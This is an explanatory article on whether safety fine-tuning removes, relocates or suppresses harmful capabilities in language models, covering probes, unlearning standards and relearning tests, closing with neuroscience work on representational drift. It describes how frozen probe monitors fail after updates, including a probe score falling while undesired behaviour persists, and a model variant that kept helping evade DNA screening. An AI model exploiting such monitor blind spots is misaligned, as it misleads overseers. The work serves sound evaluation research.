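# Telling whether safety fine-tuning removes a capability or only moves where it is represented

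## Three things fine-tuning can do to a harmful capability

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that developers give a language model after its main training so that it stops producing harmful output. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During the main training, or pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, some of which describe dangerous things. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights a little further, using a much smaller set of examples.

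Suppose a model gives a correct, workable procedure when asked how to make a certain toxin, but refuses after its developer fine-tunes it. Its behaviour has changed, but we can't tell from the refusal alone what happened to the procedure. Fine-tuning may have removed it from the weights, changed the form in which they store it, or left it where it was and only stopped the model from writing it out.

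Developers have two main ways to produce such a change, refusal training and unlearning. In refusal training, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines similar requests by itself. Unlearning targets the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), defines it as removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. These data are called the forget set, which for the toxin might be a few hundred papers and manuals. The most widely used technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights at each step to make the text in the forget set less probable. Developers usually combine it with normal training on other text to preserve the model's other capabilities.

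Refusal training and gradient ascent both score the model on its output. A model that has lost the toxin procedure can get the same score as one that withholds it, so the score alone does not steer training toward either outcome.

### Activations, directions and probes

To find out which of these happened, researchers examine the model's activations. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which some concept varies. A simple way to find a direction is to take the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues did in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

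A linear probe reads a property from activations by taking a weighted sum of the numbers and comparing it with a threshold. For a whole prompt, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, average that sum over the tokens and add a constant:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples.

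Probes are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models. Before the models were updated, the median AUC was 0.95 for detecting harmful requests and 0.85 for detecting personal information. A high AUC means that a weighted sum can pick out the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. A low AUC shows only that this particular probe missed the information.

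### Removal, relocation and suppression

Removal means that the model no longer retains the toxin procedure in any form that would help it relearn the procedure faster than a model that never had it. The comparison is necessary because a capable model can learn toxin chemistry if trained on it, so relearning the procedure does not prove that the model had retained it. Formal criteria for removal build on the same comparison.

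In relocation, the network still encodes the procedure in usable form, but along different directions than before fine-tuning. A researcher who checks only the original directions afterwards finds nothing and may wrongly report that the capability was removed. Relocation would not by itself make the model refuse, since the later layers could adapt to the new directions and keep using the procedure. The model stops giving the answer only if those layers still use the old directions, or if the training also blocks the answer at a later point in the network.

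How well an old probe works after fine-tuning depends heavily on how far the relevant direction has moved. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then tested them on chat models and reasoning models derived from those base models. The reasoning models were made by distillation (training on another model's answers). The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in the derived models, yet the old probes' AUC stayed about the same. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so a probe aimed along the old direction still picks up about four fifths of any difference along the new one. At 90 degrees it would pick up none. Duan found larger losses after ordinary fine-tuning. Many unchanged probes became much less accurate, but newly trained ones recovered most of the lost performance,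 so the information had usually survived and moved.

Under suppression, the procedure stays where it was in the model, but the model no longer acts on it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains how this can happen by dividing a model into a backbone, which computes the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of knowledge can keep almost all of it out of the output, however much remains in the backbone. This argument shows that suppression is possible, and Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, provides evidence that it happens in image classifiers. Jang took classifiers treated with 12 unlearning methods, located the internal features specific to a supposedly forgotten class, and used them to steer the network while it ran. For most of the methods, much of the forgotten information came back. An image class is far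 simpler than a synthesis procedure, so the result is a reason to suspect suppression in language models but doesn't measure how much of it occurs there.

A single round of fine-tuning can also mix these outcomes, weakening part of the procedure, shifting another part and blocking the rest. Published terms do not match these outcomes exactly. Shankar and colleagues distinguish behavioural suppression, "representation-level attenuation" and true forgetting, where attenuation means that the knowledge has become weaker inside the model but remains partly recoverable. Their scheme ranks how much knowledge is left and has no separate category for knowledge that is fully intact but has moved. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey, sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend, so gradient ascent counts as removal and training a model to reply "I don't know" counts as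 suppression. They also discuss findings that many of the methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it, which is a good reason not to infer a method's result from its name.

### Recognition, knowledge and disposition

In the toxin example, "the harmful representation" could refer to the model's recognition that the question is dangerous, its knowledge of how to make the toxin, or its disposition to comply. A person can have some of these without the others. A receptionist can tell that a caller asking for a toxin recipe is dangerous without knowing any chemistry, and a toxicologist who knows the recipe may refuse to share it.

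If a model declines the toxin question but still explains how to treat a poisoning, something in its activations must distinguish the two requests. Refusal training is therefore likely to preserve that signal, and may sharpen it. Refusal depends on the signal, so finding a strong harmfulness direction after training doesn't show whether the procedure is still in the weights. The signal is also distinct from the refusal itself. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and *HARC* (2026) reproduced the separation in five model families.

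Knowledge and disposition separate just as clearly in a current model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of OpenAI's flagship model, all built on one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) but with different safeguards. On a test of practical virology four variants scored between about 59% and 62%, against 21.6% for human experts. On a separate task, which asks for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders, refusals ran from none to all:

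| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| External classifiers off, early version | 2% |
| External classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The two tests measure different things, and the virology scores exclude any question that a variant refused, so they show what the model can answer rather than what an ordinary user would get. Even so, if the safeguards worked by removing knowledge, it would be hard to explain why the variants knew nearly the same amount when their refusal rates were at opposite extremes. In some cases, the early version also replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion, so it seems to have recognized the danger without refusing.

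The probe results described so far concern recognition of what a prompt contains. Training a probe requires a label for each example, such as whether a request is harmful. Knowledge of a procedure with a dozen steps doesn't reduce to a single yes or no, and Shankar and colleagues describe such knowledge as spread across many weights and overlapping with other knowledge. It may therefore not move or stay in place in the same way as a harmfulness direction. Even for recognition, probes can be imprecise. On one independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged as harmful between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

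### What depends on the answer

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them again. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning brought back what refusal training or unlearning had taken away. Whether the toxin procedure was suppressed or relocated matters little to an attacker who can do this, because in both cases the model still contains something to recover. If the procedure had been removed, the attacker would have to supply the knowledge.

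That costs more, though not always much. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing data. This restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Developers have nonetheless sometimes cited this kind of filtering to justify releasing weights openly, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

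In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that it had fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the company's closed model o3, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This more direct test measures what an attacker could get out of the model, at least with the testers' methods and effort, without determining where a capability is represented.

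Companies also use probes to monitor live traffic. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has deployed probes against misuse in Gemini. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* screens every exchange with Claude using a linear probe and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Relocation is the most worrying outcome for these monitors, because the probe still measures the old direction after an update has moved the signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes how the score of a frozen probe, one that stays unchanged while the model changes, can fall while the undesired behaviour persists, which would look like an improvement to an operator who watched only the score.

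A developer may also want to claim that a model cannot do something. AISI calls this an inability argument and points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making it. Strong evidence that a capability is absent takes many trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the problem as a statistical test against a safety threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would be too high. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, a tester can rule out a success rate of p₀ or more at the usual 5% level only when (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For a threshold of 1%, that takes 299 straight failures.

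Repeated trials cannot show that a model lacks a capability if the model is refusing. The updated GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused every request on the DNA-screening task, so it would have failed every trial, while the variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task. *Safety Cases* (2024) addresses this problem in its standard inability argument by requiring that the model fail its test tasks even after fine-tuning on them. This fine-tuning exposes much of what refusal training hides, but it can also teach a model a capability it had lost.

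## What would count as removal

Telling a hidden capability from a newly learned one takes a standard for what removal means. Researchers have used four, under which a capability or property counts as removed when:

- the model is indistinguishable from one trained without the relevant data, called a never-trained reference
- the model's activations carry no information about the property
- no reader of a specified kind, such as a linear probe, can extract the property from the activations
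- regaining the capability takes as much training as learning it for the first time

One model can pass some of these and fail others, as a small example shows.

### A two-class example

Suppose a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along one axis, where harmful requests average +1 and harmless ones average −1. Requests scatter around these averages in a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction. Half of all requests are harmful. The best probe classifies requests above 0 as harmful. It is right 84% of the time and has an AUC of 0.92.

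If fine-tuning rotates the code by an angle θ, the averages on the old axis shrink to +cos θ and −cos θ. A frozen probe is then right with probability Φ(cos θ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At 60 degrees that is 69%, and at 90 degrees it is 50%, no better than guessing. A probe refitted on labelled examples finds the new axis and scores 84% at any angle. The frozen probe would also recover its accuracy if someone could estimate an alignment map back to the old coordinates.

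Fine-tuning might instead shift both classes by +2, to averages of +3 and +1. With its threshold still at 0, the old probe catches nearly every harmful request but wrongly flags 84% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy falls to 58%. Its AUC stays at 0.92 because adding 2 to every score doesn't change their order. Moving the threshold to 2 restores the probe's accuracy without retraining.

A change that is harder to detect involves a second axis, where values are centred on +1 for English prompts and −1 for French ones, with the same scatter. Suppose the fine-tuned model flips the sign of its harmfulness code whenever the prompt is in French. Harmful requests now cluster around (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones around (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). This is an XOR ("exclusive or") code, in which neither coordinate alone indicates the class, but harmful requests tend to have two coordinates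 of the same sign. Both classes average (0, 0), so a refitted linear probe learns nothing. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two coordinates is still right 73% of the time.

| Change to the code | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Refitted linear probe, accuracy | Best possible reader, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| Rotation by 60° | 69% | 0.76 | 84% | 84% |
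| Rotation by 90° | 50% | 0.50 | 84% | 84% |
| Shift by +2 | 58% | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| XOR code | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 73% |

### Matching a model that never had the data

The strictest standard compares whole models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data end with different weights. A common approximate version, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires that for every set R of possible models

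Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If they are small, nobody who receives one of the models can reliably tell which procedure produced it. A recent survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), still uses the retrained model as the reference for requests to delete training data.

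A model can match one retrained without the forget set and still keep the capability. Suppose the forget set holds a hundred papers on a toxin, but a textbook elsewhere in the training data gives the same procedure. The retrained model can still explain how to make the toxin, so a model that matches it should too. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two goals in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Untraining reverses the effect of the examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their sense, treats those examples as a sample of a behaviour and aims to match a model that never saw any example of it.

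A developer worried about toxins wants to remove a skill, which is harder to specify than a set of training examples. Nobody can list every passage in a pretraining corpus that contributes to a skill, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers working on large pretrained models usually don't control the training set or know which examples produced which behaviour. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these abilities from their definition.

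Reaching the target is also a problem. Many unlearning methods are "local", meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, considered two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then applied the same gradient ascent to both. They proved, for linear regression with more parameters than data points, that the gap between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps. At most one of the models can then stay close to any single retrained reference.

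They found the same dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model on four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one of them, a set of safety refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent cut the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. A developer who knows the order of training could make the comparison fairer by retraining a reference model in the same order. The result is therefore a limit on methods that ignore a model's history, and it doesn't make the never-trained model a bad standard.

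### No information left in the activations

Most developers can't retrain a large model to get a reference, so it is tempting to look for a standard that needs only the treated model. Mutual information seems to offer one. It measures how much the activations Z reduce uncertainty about a label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. In the two-class example, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and knowing a request's position on the original axis reduces it by about 0.49 bits. Rotating or shifting the code doesn't change that reduction, because anyone who knows the change can undo it. The same is true of every invertible re-encoding, however complicated, so testing for zero mutual information would never misclassify relocation as removal.

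Unfortunately, language models can't pass this test. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a standard transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's output varies smoothly with its weights, so two prompts can share an activation only at weight settings that together take up zero volume. Random initialization misses those settings with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't lead into them. The proof doesn't cover some engineered cases, such as two tokens with identical embeddings or weights rounded to a few values, but in billions of comparisons across six real models, they found no two prompts with the same activations. They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from a single layer's activations by working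 from left to right, trying candidate tokens until the computed activation matches the observed one.

If a model's complete activations identify the prompt, they carry full information about anything the prompt determines. That includes whether a request is harmful, since this depends on its text, and it holds even for an untrained network with random weights. It also includes the correct answer to a question. Someone who already knew toxin chemistry could work out the question from the activations and supply the procedure without using anything the model had learned. Safety training therefore can't reduce the mutual information between the activations and the correct answer to zero, and a value above zero doesn't show that the model knows anything.

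Models differ in how much work a reader has to do. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same inversion problem in GPT-2, a small language model. It attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, since a single correct answer always exists.

### Nothing a given reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that work into the definition of information. They give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but to a reader without that power they are almost worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, and define usable information as

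I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves given the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes with a logistic output, the original, rotated and shifted codes in the example each have 0.49 bits of usable information, and the XOR code has none. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same general point that a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information, little of which is usable.

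Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message creates usable information. Multiplying the two coordinates of the XOR code does too, because a linear probe can then decode the result. Each layer of a network processes the output of the one before, so a property that no linear probe can find at one layer may be easy to find a few layers later.

For linear readers there is an exact test. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. One half of the proof is short. Training normally uses a convex loss, and for such a loss a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average point. If all the classes share that point, the predictor can't beat a constant. Their method, also called LEACE,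 makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. In the example, LEACE flattens the original code's harmfulness axis to a single value, so no reader can recover any information from that axis. It doesn't change the XOR code, because the averages are already equal. On a real task, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linearly predicting gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies to chance. Accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

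The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to accuracy or AUC. In the XOR example, a linear rule that classifies a request as harmful only when its two coordinates add up to more than 1.7 is right 59% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the same gap for AUC. Suppose every harmless request scores 0, while three quarters of harmful ones score +1 and the rest score −3. Both classes average 0, but the AUC is 0.75 because a random harmful request outscores a random harmless one 75% of the time. So an AUC above 0.5 after linear erasure doesn't mean the erasure went wrong.

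Hiding a property from one kind of classifier often leaves it detectable by another. Xu and colleagues tested this on three fairness datasets, using features trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks. The features hid the attribute from that family, but other families could still recover it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. A claim of removal by this standard is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of classifier cannot recover the property.

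*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors to test whether a text's activations show that it belonged to the forget set. It defines residual knowledge as the information about membership that the model's activations share before and after unlearning. The paper estimates this with two logistic probes, one for the model before unlearning and one for the model after, that must make the same predictions. Each probe learns its own model's coordinates, so information still counts as residual if unlearning only rotates its representation.

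| Llama 8B after | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 0.002 |

NPO and SimNPO train the model to assign lower probability to the forgotten answers, and RMU distorts its activations on forget-set text. The near-zero figure for the retrained model suggests that the measure tracks the effect of training on the data. The measure also correlated with how well two attacks restored the forgotten material (0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning, depending on the model family). This correlation was stronger than that of a standard membership test.

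RMU's low score is harder to interpret because a logistic probe would fail on scrambled activations whether or not the knowledge survived. Yoon and colleagues class methods like RMU as obfuscation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is a lower bound, so a low score is weak evidence that removal succeeded, even though a high score is good evidence that it failed.

### When the probe does the work

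A more powerful probe could address the XOR problem, but it risks the opposite error. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. The probe may therefore be learning to identify harmful requests itself, much as a text classifier would, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute that ability to the model.

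Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect when a probe memorizes answers instead of reading them from the model's representations. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must be identifying the words and memorizing the answers. The gap between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity. On the early language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far more able to memorize, so its success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

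Researchers still use the method, with controls suited to the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

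Controls also have a weakness, because they assume that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties out of a model by prompting it. Its probe scored 74% on a random-label control, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective.

A more direct check is to compare the treated model with a reference model trained without any harmful text. If the reference model also separates harmful from harmless requests with 84% accuracy, then 84% in the treated model is no sign of leftover training. *RULER* (2026) found a real case of this. One of its scores for unlearned models should be 0.50 when nothing remains, but it was higher on some datasets. The oracle baseline, which stands in for perfect unlearning, deviated in much the same way. Without this baseline,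 the higher scores would have looked like residual memory, when they actually reflected the general geometry of the data.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. Belrose and colleagues tested whether BERT uses its information about parts of speech by erasing it from one layer at a time and measuring how well the model still predicted missing words. Erasure had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. Suppression would produce a similar mismatch in a safety-trained model. In the two-class example, the frozen probe would still score 84% if the later layers stopped responding to the harmfulness axis.

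### As hard to relearn as to learn

The remaining standard is how quickly the model relearns the distinction when it is trained again, which avoids the choice of reader. Suppose the harmfulness code has rotated by 90 degrees while the later layers still read the old axis. The model behaves as if it can't tell the classes apart, but a little fine-tuning could redirect those layers to the new axis. A model that never had the distinction would have to learn it first. Relearning should therefore be quick after both relocation and suppression, and an experimenter doesn't have to know which direction to examine.

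The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a formal measure of removal called the Anamnesis Index. The index is the time the treated model needs to return to within a set margin of its original accuracy, divided by the time a never-trained model needs to reach the same level. A value near 1 indicates removal, and a value well below 1 indicates that some of the capability remains.

The result depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) first used the original model's loss on the forgotten data. Most methods reached that loss within one pass through those data, so the researchers chose a stricter threshold that could tell the methods apart. A high index also doesn't prove removal, because a treatment that made the weights harder to train in general would raise the index without removing anything. The never-trained model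 may also learn quickly if it already knows the surrounding chemistry, which would make a difference between it and the treated model hard to detect. Experiments are needed to determine how large these differences are in language models.

### Which standard deserves the name

Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to making a model match one retrained without the forgotten material. They would give other goals their own names, such as suppression, obfuscation, editing and refusal. Their main complaint is that researchers claim to delete knowledge but measure only whether the model stops giving the answers. Many benchmarks count a low score on questions about the forgotten material as success, but a retrained model might answer some of those questions correctly from other sources. A model that refuses everything would get a better forgetting score than the retrained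 model it is supposed to match.

They also describe a case that such benchmarks would miss. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. Blocking the original problems would satisfy a question-and-answer test, even though the model would keep the general reasoning skill it gained from the solutions. Their definition requires removing that skill too, to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would lack it.

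Triantafillou and colleagues would use the words almost the other way round, calling deletion of a specified dataset "untraining" and removal of a whole behaviour "unlearning". Both camps judge success against a model that never saw certain data, but they differ over which data to leave out. Yoon and colleagues think "forget harmful behaviour" has no objective boundary. It might cover only step-by-step weapons instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry. They regard drawing that line as a policy decision.

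One argument for weaker standards is that they are easier to check. Retraining a frontier model to verify one deletion is usually impractical, but anyone with access to the weights can run a probe or a relearning test. Another is that the right standard depends on its purpose. A person who asks a company to delete their records is owed a model that those records no longer influence, even if it can still infer the same facts from public sources. A developer who releases a model's weights cares about what an attacker could get out of it, and matching a retrained model provides little reassurance if the retrained model can also explain the toxin.

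For the safety question, the best measure is how much training a model needs to relearn the capability, because it reflects the advantage an attacker would gain from whatever the model retained. This measure requires comparison with a model never trained on the relevant data. Where full retraining is impossible, Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a checkpoint saved before the data entered training or a smaller model retrained without that data. A checkpoint works well for knowledge added late in fine-tuning. If a toxin procedure is scattered throughout the pretraining data, no clean checkpoint exists, and researchers have to train smaller models from scratch on filtered text.

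## Drifting codes in the brain and theories of stable readout

When a frozen probe stops working, the information it used to read may be gone or may have moved. Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity once they could follow individual brain cells for weeks. In several brain areas, the set of cells active during a familiar task kept changing, although the animal performed the task just as well. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift, and it raises the question of how the rest of the brain can still read the information.

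### A month in a virtual maze

In the best-known case, *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017), researchers trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The colour of the walls near the start indicated which way to turn at the end for a reward, and the mice then ran through a stretch where the walls were always the same. Once the mice had learned the task, the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into movement, almost every day for about a month. They found the same neurons again by matching the glowing spots in the images by position and surroundings, then checked each match by eye.

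Each day, individual neurons tended to fire at particular points in the maze, and together they covered the whole route, but the neurons that fired at each point changed across days. Driscoll and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's position, running, cue and rewards. A model fitted on one day worked well on neighbouring days but had, on average, no predictive value after several weeks. Only about 7% of the neurons kept a consistent relationship to behaviour over the whole period.

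The mice made few mistakes even on the first trials of each day, so they weren't relearning the maze daily. In a separate group of mice, the researchers used light to shut down parietal cortex on some trials, and correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance. The effect was similar weeks after the mice had mastered the task. This makes it unlikely that the drifting activity there was irrelevant to the task, although shutting down one area can disturb others.

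The researchers also trained linear decoders, the neuroscience term for linear probes, to tell left-turn trials from right-turn trials. New decoders trained each day were about equally accurate throughout the month. A frozen decoder lost accuracy over time but stayed above chance. Most of the changes involved neurons that started or stopped distinguishing the two kinds of trial, and fewer than 5% switched from favouring one kind to the other. A neuron that stops responding only weakens the decoder's weighted sum, but one that switches pushes the sum towards the wrong answer.

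### How much a fixed readout loses

Rule, Loback and colleagues (*Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, 2020) reanalysed the recordings to test whether a fixed readout could be enough for the brain. They decoded the mouse's position, speed and heading with weighted sums of neural activity. A decoder trained and tested on the same day had an average position error of 47 cm in a 4.5 m maze, where guessing gives an error of about 1.5 m. The decoder did worse the more days separated training from testing.

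That alone doesn't rule out a fixed readout. Many different sets of weights work equally well on one day, and training on one day's data doesn't favor a set that will keep working. Rule and colleagues looked for a single decoder that worked on all days. They used data from four mice, with 101 to 146 neurons tracked in each over 7 to 10 sessions spanning 7 to 15 days. In every mouse they found a fixed decoder that worked, but it did slightly worse than decoders trained for each day, a statistically significant difference.

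To see whether this was luck, they simulated random drift that degraded one-day decoders as quickly as the real drift did. A fixed decoder did substantially better on the real data than on the simulated, so the real drift was not purely random. In three of the four mice, they reproduced the result by confining the simulated drift to 14–26 dimensions, around a fifth of the total.

They also measured the direction of the drift. Their alignment score is 0 for a randomly oriented change and 1 for a change along the direction in which activity varies most with the mouse's location. The score averaged 0.15 across mice, while 95% of random changes scored below about 0.07. Drift aligned more closely with the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial, scoring 0.36. So most of the drift lies outside the directions that encode location, but enough lies within them to make any fixed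 readout fail eventually.

Rule and colleagues then calculated how much a readout would have to change to keep up. They fitted a separate decoder for each day while penalizing changes between days, by minimizing

(1 − λ) · Σ (decoding error on each day)² + λ · Σ (change in weights from each day to the next)²

With λ at 0, each day has its own best decoder, and as λ approaches 1, all the days have to share one. Between these extremes, weight changes of roughly 12 to 25% per session were enough to match the daily decoders. Connections between real neurons change by comparable amounts, so a brain could plausibly keep up with the drift if it had a way to make the right changes.

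### How a readout could keep working

The simplest possibility is that drift happens mostly in directions that don't affect the readout. Suppose a downstream neuron adds up the activity of neurons A and B. If A becomes less active and B more active by the same amount, the sum stays the same. More generally, when activity changes by Δx, the output of a readout with weights w changes by w·Δx, which is zero when the change is perpendicular to w. Much of the drift can be harmless without special coordination, because in a space of 100 dimensions, for example, the average squared cosine between a random change and any one direction is only 1/100. Small errors still add up over many days, though, and Rule and colleagues found more drift along the coding directions than chance would produce. On this account, a frozen decoder that uses the brain's own weights should work indefinitely, but one that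 an experimenter fits on a single day may fail because it may rely on directions that don't affect the brain's readout.

Alternatively, the readout could keep learning. Rule and colleagues simulated a neuron that adjusts its weights after every prediction:

w ← w + η · (target − w·x) · x

Here x is the incoming activity and η sets the speed of learning. The rule strengthens active inputs when the prediction is too low and weakens them when it is too high. With weight changes of about 10% a day, the simulated neuron did about as well as the fixed multi-day decoder. The purely random drift would have required changes of 93% a day. The simulated neuron read only 100 to 200 others, while real cortical neurons receive at least ten times as many inputs. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice, the required weight change fell below 4% a day.

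A frozen copy of such a readout would decay to chance, while a newly trained one would recover. The theory also requires a source of correct answers. The simulation used the mouse's true position as its target, but a brain would have to get its error signals from vision, the results of its actions or mismatches between brain areas. Driscoll and colleagues point out that an animal could lose a skill it doesn't practise, because the code would drift while the readout stayed fixed. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) makes error-driven learning more efficient by restricting it to the few directions in which activity currently varies most. The simulated readout tracks those directions as they change, and it learned faster and handled noisy targets better than one whose learning rule used every direction.

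Rule and O'Leary (*Self-healing codes*, 2022) showed that a readout can also correct itself for a while without any outside error signal. They simulated a neuron that fires at one location in an environment and gets its input from 100 drifting neurons. When a few of these change their tuning, the rest still make the readout neuron fire in the right place, but more weakly. Two processes known from real neurons then repair the damage. Homeostasis, which keeps a neuron's activity near a set level, responds to the weaker firing by turning on learning. Hebbian learning then strengthens inputs that are active when the readout neuron fires, including those from neurons that have recently begun to respond at the right location. The readout shifts to the new code before the old one has disappeared.

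In the simulation, Rule and O'Leary changed the input neurons one at a time until the whole population had turned over twice. With fixed weights, the readout neuron's output faded. With homeostasis alone, the output recovered at first, but the neuron's preferred location jumped at random once a substantial share of the inputs had changed. With both homeostasis and Hebbian learning, the neuron kept its original location for longer, but eventually lost it too, because Hebbian learning favours the locations that drive the most variable activity. Connections that stored a stable model of the environment kept a group of readout neurons stable for much longer, if the brain reactivated the memory often enough to correct errors while they were small. A frozen decoder has none of these corrections, so it should fail once the code has turned over. Before then, its output should shrink but still peak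 in the right place, so an experimenter could compensate for a time by rescaling the output.

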